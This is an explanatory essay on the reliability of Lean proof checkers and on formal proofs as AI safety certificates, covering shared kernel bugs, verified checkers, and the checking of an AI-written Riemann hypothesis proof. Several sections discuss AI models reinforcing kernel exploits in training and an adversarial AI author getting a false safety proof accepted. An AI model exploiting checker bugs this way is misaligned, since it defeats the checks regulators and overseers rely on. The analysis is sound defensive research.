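Suppose, for illustration, that both rates are one in a million. If the faults are independent, the joint rate is one in a trillion. If checker 2 instead accepts 1% of the false proofs that checker 1 accepts, the joint rate is one in 100 million, or 10,000 times higher. A few shared faults therefore add far more to the joint rate than all the separate ones.

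John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence system, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of these inputs, about ten times as many as expected if faults were independent, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

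Proof checkers can share faults in the same way, or through copied code. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug through code ported from the official kernel. Nanoda was written separately but still shared the August 2026 fault in recognising propositions.

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the official kernel in the summer of 2026, and nanoda shared one of them, as far as anyone has reported. If that proportion is typical, adding nanoda reduces the risk from such bugs by roughly a factor of eight. With only eight cases, though, the true shared proportion could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about half.

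Running more checkers helps if at least one of them lacks the bugs that a false proof exploits. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the August fault that let false proofs through both the official kernel and nanoda (The Lean Language Reference). But running all three in July would presumably not have stopped the Collatz proof, since it exploited both the bug that lean4lean had inherited and another in the week-old nanoda.

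Requiring both checkers to accept also makes training less likely to reinforce an exploit. Suppose one attempt in a million contains an exploit for checker 1 and, independently, one in a million contains an exploit for checker 2. Over 100 million attempts, the chance that any attempt contains both is about one in 10,000. An attempt with only one of them gets no reward. This advantage disappears if the model can already exploit a bug in each checker, for instance from public reports, because it can then put both exploits into one proof.

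### Has a second checker ever caught a kernel error?

In July 2026 Paulson compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no kernel error that an independent checker had caught.

Three pieces of evidence seem to count against him:

- Nanoda rejects the false arithmetic proof of 2022. But this was presumably a later rerun, so nanoda did not reveal the bug.
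- Coqchk exposed the universe constraints that Coq was losing between files. But it did so because it reread saved files, not because somebody had written it separately.
- Nanoda caught all the faults that OpenAI's security model found in Lean's kernel, according to de Moura, who published this two days after Paulson's post. But the model had been searching the kernel, and no disagreement between checkers had led it there.

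Paulson is therefore right that independent checkers have not discovered kernel bugs, but that is a poor measure of their value to a trainer or an auditor, who needs a checker to block false proofs, whoever finds the bug. Checkers can give different results only on proofs that exploit a bug, which honest users almost never write. When people deliberately wrote such proofs in 2026, an up-to-date version of nanoda usually rejected them.

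After the Collatz proof, Lean's developers began to follow nanoda's updates daily and turned it on by default on Comparator's public website.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Carneiro lists independent reimplementation and formal verification as defences besides testing, which tends to miss soundness bugs. Verification covers every possible input, but it guarantees only what the proved theorem states.

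| Project | What the proof establishes | Main assumptions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light proof | the logic's rules cannot derive False | a larger universe of sets | definitions, OCaml |
| Candle | the running program produces only true theorems | a suitable universe of sets | hardware, operating system |
| MetaCoq | the checker follows the rules of Rocq's core | every computation ends; the termination check works | modules, the termination check |
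| lean4lean | the code follows written rules for Lean | consistency of set theory | inductive types, as of August 2026; compiler and runtime |
| con-leche | everything it accepts has a model in set theory | consistency of set theory | compiler, runtime, hardware |
| con-ron | the Rust code follows con-leche's algorithm | those of con-leche; a correct model of Rust | Rust's compiler, hardware |

Harrison's 2006 proof also covers a simplified kernel, but not the OCaml tricks that Adams described. Candle's theorem rules out those tricks because it covers any program a user runs inside the prover. The theorem was checked in HOL4, so one also has to trust HOL4's kernel. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" choice for people who care most about soundness.

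MetaCoq, now MetaRocq, would exclude mistakes such as a wrong de Bruijn index in the typing rules. But it assumes the termination check is correct, and most of Rocq's recent bugs have been in that check.

Lean4lean has separate parts for the theory of Lean and for the proof that its code follows the theory. Since the code stays close to the official C++ kernel, a failed proof step can reveal a bug in both, as it did with the overflow. In October 2026 de Moura expected Carneiro's project to be complete within a few months. By December Breitner had passed on rumours that an AI had finished the theory, but nobody had published the result.

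### How con-leche works

Breitner did not want to wait for lean4lean, so on 30 July 2026 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps inside a small proof system for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified one term to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. Such a checker needs no general correctness proof, because it produces evidence for each proof it accepts. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

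Con-leche replaces all those separate justifications with one proof about the checker. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model, which interprets every type as a set and every member of the type as an element of that set. False has no members, so it becomes the empty set. An accepted proof of False would have to be an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

This rules out both programming errors in the checking algorithm, such as a forgotten test on a parameter, and contradictions in the rules it implements, if set theory is consistent. It does not cover Lean's compiler or runtime. Con-leche is a compiled Lean program, so a fault like the overflowing reference count could still make it give the wrong result.

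Con-ron is meant to close this gap. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so the two checkers are close to independent for this class of bug. However, both rely on the same theorem about con-leche, so if that theorem is weaker than people think, the problem affects both.

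Con-leche's verification is also circular, because Lean's official kernel checked its proof, and a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a gap in that proof. This is less of a concern because the Arena uses con-leche as one of its tests, and two other checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, both accept it.

The checker con-leche is fast even though it is verified. On Mathlib it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, con-leche takes 17.0 minutes, nanoda 16.0, the official kernel 33.7 and lean4lean 40.3. These times depend on the machine and the number of threads.

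### The limit that Gödel's theorem sets

Every consistency proof in the table relies on an assumption about sets or computation, and no further work can remove all such assumptions. If Lean could prove without any assumption that con-leche never accepts a proof of False, it would in effect have proved its own consistency, because con-leche accepts ordinary Lean proofs. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out unless Lean is inconsistent.

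Harrison faced the same obstacle and got around it in two ways. He proved in HOL that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. He also proved that full HOL is consistent, but had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets.

For Lean, the usual axioms of set theory are too weak an assumption. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proved that even a fragment of Lean's type theory, with excluded middle as its only added assumption, can prove that the set theory ZF is consistent. It follows that ZF cannot prove the fragment consistent:

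1. Suppose ZF could prove that the fragment is consistent.
2. If ZF were inconsistent, some finite proof would show it, and the fragment could confirm this by calculation.
3. The fragment also proves that ZF is consistent, so it would then contradict itself.
4. ZF can follow this argument. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids unless ZF is inconsistent.

This is why proofs about the whole of Lean assume the large cardinals mentioned at the start.

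Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. If the standard set theory ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent even with the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" added. Bresolin and Mamino gave a stronger guarantee for statements of second-order arithmetic, which concern natural numbers and sets of them. Lean can prove such a statement exactly when ZFC with infinitely many of these cardinals can. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of this kind, so a valid Lean proof of it assumes no more than ZFC with those cardinals.

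### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records how far the checks had got by 22:05 UTC that evening.

| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 modules | not given |
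| Official kernel | exported text | still running | one thread only |
| nanoda | exported text | accepted | 28 minutes, 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | exported text | accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds, 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled files | accepted, with a higher step limit for five modules | not given |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | exported text | declined | not given |

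The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof, neither accepting nor rejecting it, because they did not support one of its types. This is a safe way to fail, but a verified checker is of little use for a proof it cannot process.

Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the library. A comparison mode in con-leche matched the theorem with Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

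The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file, Comparator had confirmed the statement, and the official kernel and con-ron had accepted the export. A false proof could have passed all of these checks only by exploiting faults in C++, Rust and Lean programs at once, two of which had correctness proofs. The checkers' agreement is much stronger evidence than any one kernel could provide, although the communities' claim that the verified checkers "cannot accept a false proof" holds only if their compilers and hardware also work correctly.

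### Tens of millions of lines

The exported Riemann proof is 61.6 GB of text. Con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory to check it, and Sutherland advises about 100 GB for a full run of Comparator. Compiling the source can take more memory. When Buzzard first tried to compile Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 GB.

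If exports grow in proportion to the source, the project of more than 50 million lines that de Moura mentions would produce over 180 GB of text. He has also seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines, which would produce about 3.6 TB. He writes that the current method does not scale to projects this large. Lean's developers are working on a compact binary format and on incremental checking, in which an external checker processes only what has changed.

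Both remedies introduce something else that must be trusted. A binary format needs a reader that can withstand malformed files, a weakness Comparator avoids by using text. Incremental checking needs a reliable record of what a checker has already accepted, because anyone who can alter that record can get a false theorem accepted without giving the checker a proof.

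## What does a checked proof show when it is used as a safety certificate?

A safety certificate is a claim that a system will not cause some specified harm, backed by evidence that others can check. If the evidence is a formal proof, a regulator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. This makes proofs attractive for controlling AI systems that people have little other reason to trust.

### From provable hardware to verified software

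*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making such proofs a condition for running powerful AI. Software would carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, and chips would not run code without one. A DNA synthesis machine would also need a proof of safety before it operated. AI could write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that even the most powerful AI could not fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, because people can check proofs easily and reliably. They cited a Metamath verifier only 300 lines long. But an AI could fake safety without proving a false theorem if it got a checker to accept an invalid proof, and even Metamath verifiers have had soundness bugs.

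*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it fails. For a self-driving car, the world model would include other road users and the weather, and the specification would be a set of driving rules.

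The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach. One aim was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has since changed course. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models improved so quickly that developing specialised ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. In May 2026 its new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

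A funding call from the same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for verified security software and for an independent team to try to break it. It calls the proof checker "the single point of trust" and predicts that AI proof search will find the checker's flaws. Six months earlier, ARIA had stressed that a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests. Both statements are reasonable, because a proof has to cover every case and not just the tested ones, but a kernel bug can make every statement provable.

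### Does a proof only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the safety problem around, because developers still have to convince people that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that an adequate world model is possible, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagrees in the comments, arguing that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience and that engineers can design systems to be provably safe.

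Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gave an example that doesn't depend on physics. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, but the program might still send harmless-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. This is a serious problem for a broad specification such as "causes no harm", but not for a narrow one such as "never reveals this key".

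People are even harder to model than servers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this soundly for human psychology. The guarantee has a gap if the set leaves out something people actually do, but no useful system will pass if the set includes almost any behaviour.

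Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them. They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a system makes one decision per second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 92% over one day but only 7.5% over 30 days. These are lower bounds, so the system may be much safer than the proof shows.

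### Adding up the links

A certificate depends on six links, and its claim can be false only if at least one of them is broken. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(claim is false) ≤ p(specification) + p(world model) + p(proof) + p(checker) + p(compiler) + p(hardware)

where each term is the probability that the link is broken, given that the checker has accepted the proof. The bound holds even if the links tend to fail together. It may be too pessimistic, since a system can be safe despite a broken link.

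The figures in this table are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Link | What has to be true | Honest author | Adversarial author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | it rules out the harm that people care about | 2% | 2% |
| World model | it covers what really happens | 3% | 3% |
| Proof | it is about the system in use | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Checker | it accepted a valid proof | 0.0002% | 17% |
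| Compiler | the machine code matches the verified program | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hardware | the chip runs the machine code correctly | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sum | | 5.2% | 22% |

The checker's figures come from e/(q + e), the false share of accepted proofs, where q is the chance that an attempt finds a real proof and e is the chance that it triggers a bug. The honest author finds a real proof half the time and triggers a bug by accident once in a million attempts, so about two in a million accepted proofs are false. The checker therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and a perfect checker would not noticeably improve the certificate. Effort would be better spent on the specification and the world model.

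The adversarial author is an AI model that tries to get the certificate by any means. It also finds a real proof 50% of the time, but it finds an exploit another 10% of the time. One in six accepted proofs is then false, and the checker accounts for about three quarters of the total. If a second checker stopped seven out of eight exploits, as nanoda apparently did with the Lean bugs of summer 2026, the total would fall to just under 8%.

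An adversarial author could also attack the other links, so 2% for the specification is probably too low in that column. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows how easy it can be to attack the specification. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. Karazoupis wrote this condition as (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so p = q = 3 works for every n. All six of Lean's kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true.

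### Which links have broken?

Proofs do not guarantee that a whole system is free of bugs. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in formally verified distributed systems. A test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows more precisely where such bugs can occur.

One of the library's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails). The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, which ran the test, would not give up early because it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times.

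They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two faults elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives trusted the file size stated in the archive. A 156-byte file could claim to contain an enormous amount of data, and the program would run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered this part.
- Lean's runtime could miscalculate how much memory it needed. If a program asked for nearly the largest possible amount, the total wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit.

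The missing theorems for the archive reader are a gap in the specification. The runtime fault is in the compiler link, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A checker that uses the same runtime could have the same fault, so one mistake can break two links.

The theorem about compression is also weaker than it sounds. On its own, it would hold for a program that "compresses" data by leaving it unchanged. And it does not cover files the program didn't produce, which are the files an attacker would send.

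kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, the verified C compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. In an American defence programme, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with a crew. Hardware is a weaker point. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

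This evidence suggests that proofs work well for what they cover, and that most failures occur at the edges of that coverage. But it comes from systems whose authors wanted them to be correct, so we can infer little from it about how often the checker would fail against an adversarial author.

### Four questions about AI-written proofs

In November 2026 Xena proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

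1. Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first question is about the specification, the next two are about the proof, and the last is about the checker. A safety certificate raises further questions about the world model, the compiler and the hardware, which don't apply to a theorem of pure mathematics.

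These questions matter for the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. In these cases, Lean's check is therefore not direct evidence for the paper's main theorem. For the other papers, Xena had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail.

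Some mistakes make a formal statement false, so any attempt to prove it will fail. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Xena similarly considers Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups to be the best evidence that the formal statement is right. This is reasonable for accidental errors, which often make a theorem false. But a proof doesn't rule out an error that makes the theorem easier to prove, like the one in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture.

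*The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a small website written by AI models, applies the same questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. It reports that six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The sample is tiny, but it shows errors in the description of the results, which no kernel checks.

### What to do when a bug becomes public

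A certificate may have to last for years. If Rocq's average of 2.4 soundness bugs a year continued, about 24 would become public during the life of a ten-year certificate. Most would not affect it, but somebody would have to find out each time. That requires four steps:

1. Identify the certificates that relied on an affected version. Each certificate therefore needs a record of the exact versions of the checker, libraries and compiler.
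2. Tell the people who rely on those certificates that a recheck is pending. The issuer needs to know who they are.
3. Recheck the stored proof with the repaired kernel and at least one other checker.
4. Renew the certificate if the proof passes. If it fails, suspend the certificate and find out whether the proof exploited the bug or is merely incompatible with the new version.

The Collatz bug showed how the first two steps can go wrong, since the public notices listed different versions as affected. Brossard also complained that Lean had no published security policy and had not turned on GitHub's private vulnerability reporting. Rechecking is easier now that Lean has a single command for it, which de Moura introduced partly in response to such bugs.

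Stored proof terms are useful for the third step. Paulson considers them a needless burden because an LCF-style prover can do without them. Its users can keep the original proof scripts and rerun them on the repaired version, but old scripts may no longer work. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files did not compile with Lean 4.36.0, and Lean listed an extra axiom for eight theorems in other files, although nobody had changed the files. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions named the Lean version to use. An exported proof avoids this problem, so storing one seems worthwhile for a certificate, even if it is a nuisance in everyday mathematics.

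### What existing certification schemes require

Two established schemes accept formal proofs as evidence. The Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires formal verification of the design at its highest level, EAL7. The aviation software standard DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333.

If a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C requires the developer to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. DO-333 also requires a justification that the analysis method is sound. For AI-written proofs, these requirements would sensibly apply to the checker. The model that finds a proof would not need qualification, because the checker verifies its output.

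Brossard argues that if a developer had used Lean to produce evidence for such a scheme, the Collatz bug would have undermined that evidence until a repaired kernel rechecked it. Tool qualification was also designed mainly for accidental errors, so a checker could qualify on its good record with honest engineers even if an adversarial AI model can still fool it. A scheme for AI-written certificates would need to include deliberate attempts to break the checker, as ARIA does for the systems it funds.

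### Why a certificate needs a higher standard than a reward

Suppose one accepted proof in 1,000 is false. A trainer who rewards a million accepted proofs then reinforces 1,000 false ones. If these mistakes are unrelated, the other 999,000 rewards will probably outweigh them. A regulator who certifies 1,000 systems at the same error rate should expect one invalid certificate, and the 999 valid ones do not protect the people who rely on that system.

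A regulator can also check each proof much more thoroughly than a training harness, which may have to judge thousands of proofs in each round. The regulator can spend days on a single proof, run every available checker and pay experts to read the specification.

But errors that a trainer tolerates can later cause problems for a regulator. If a model learns a kernel exploit during training and later writes safety proofs, the regulator is dealing with an adversarial author that could reuse the exploit to get a false proof accepted.
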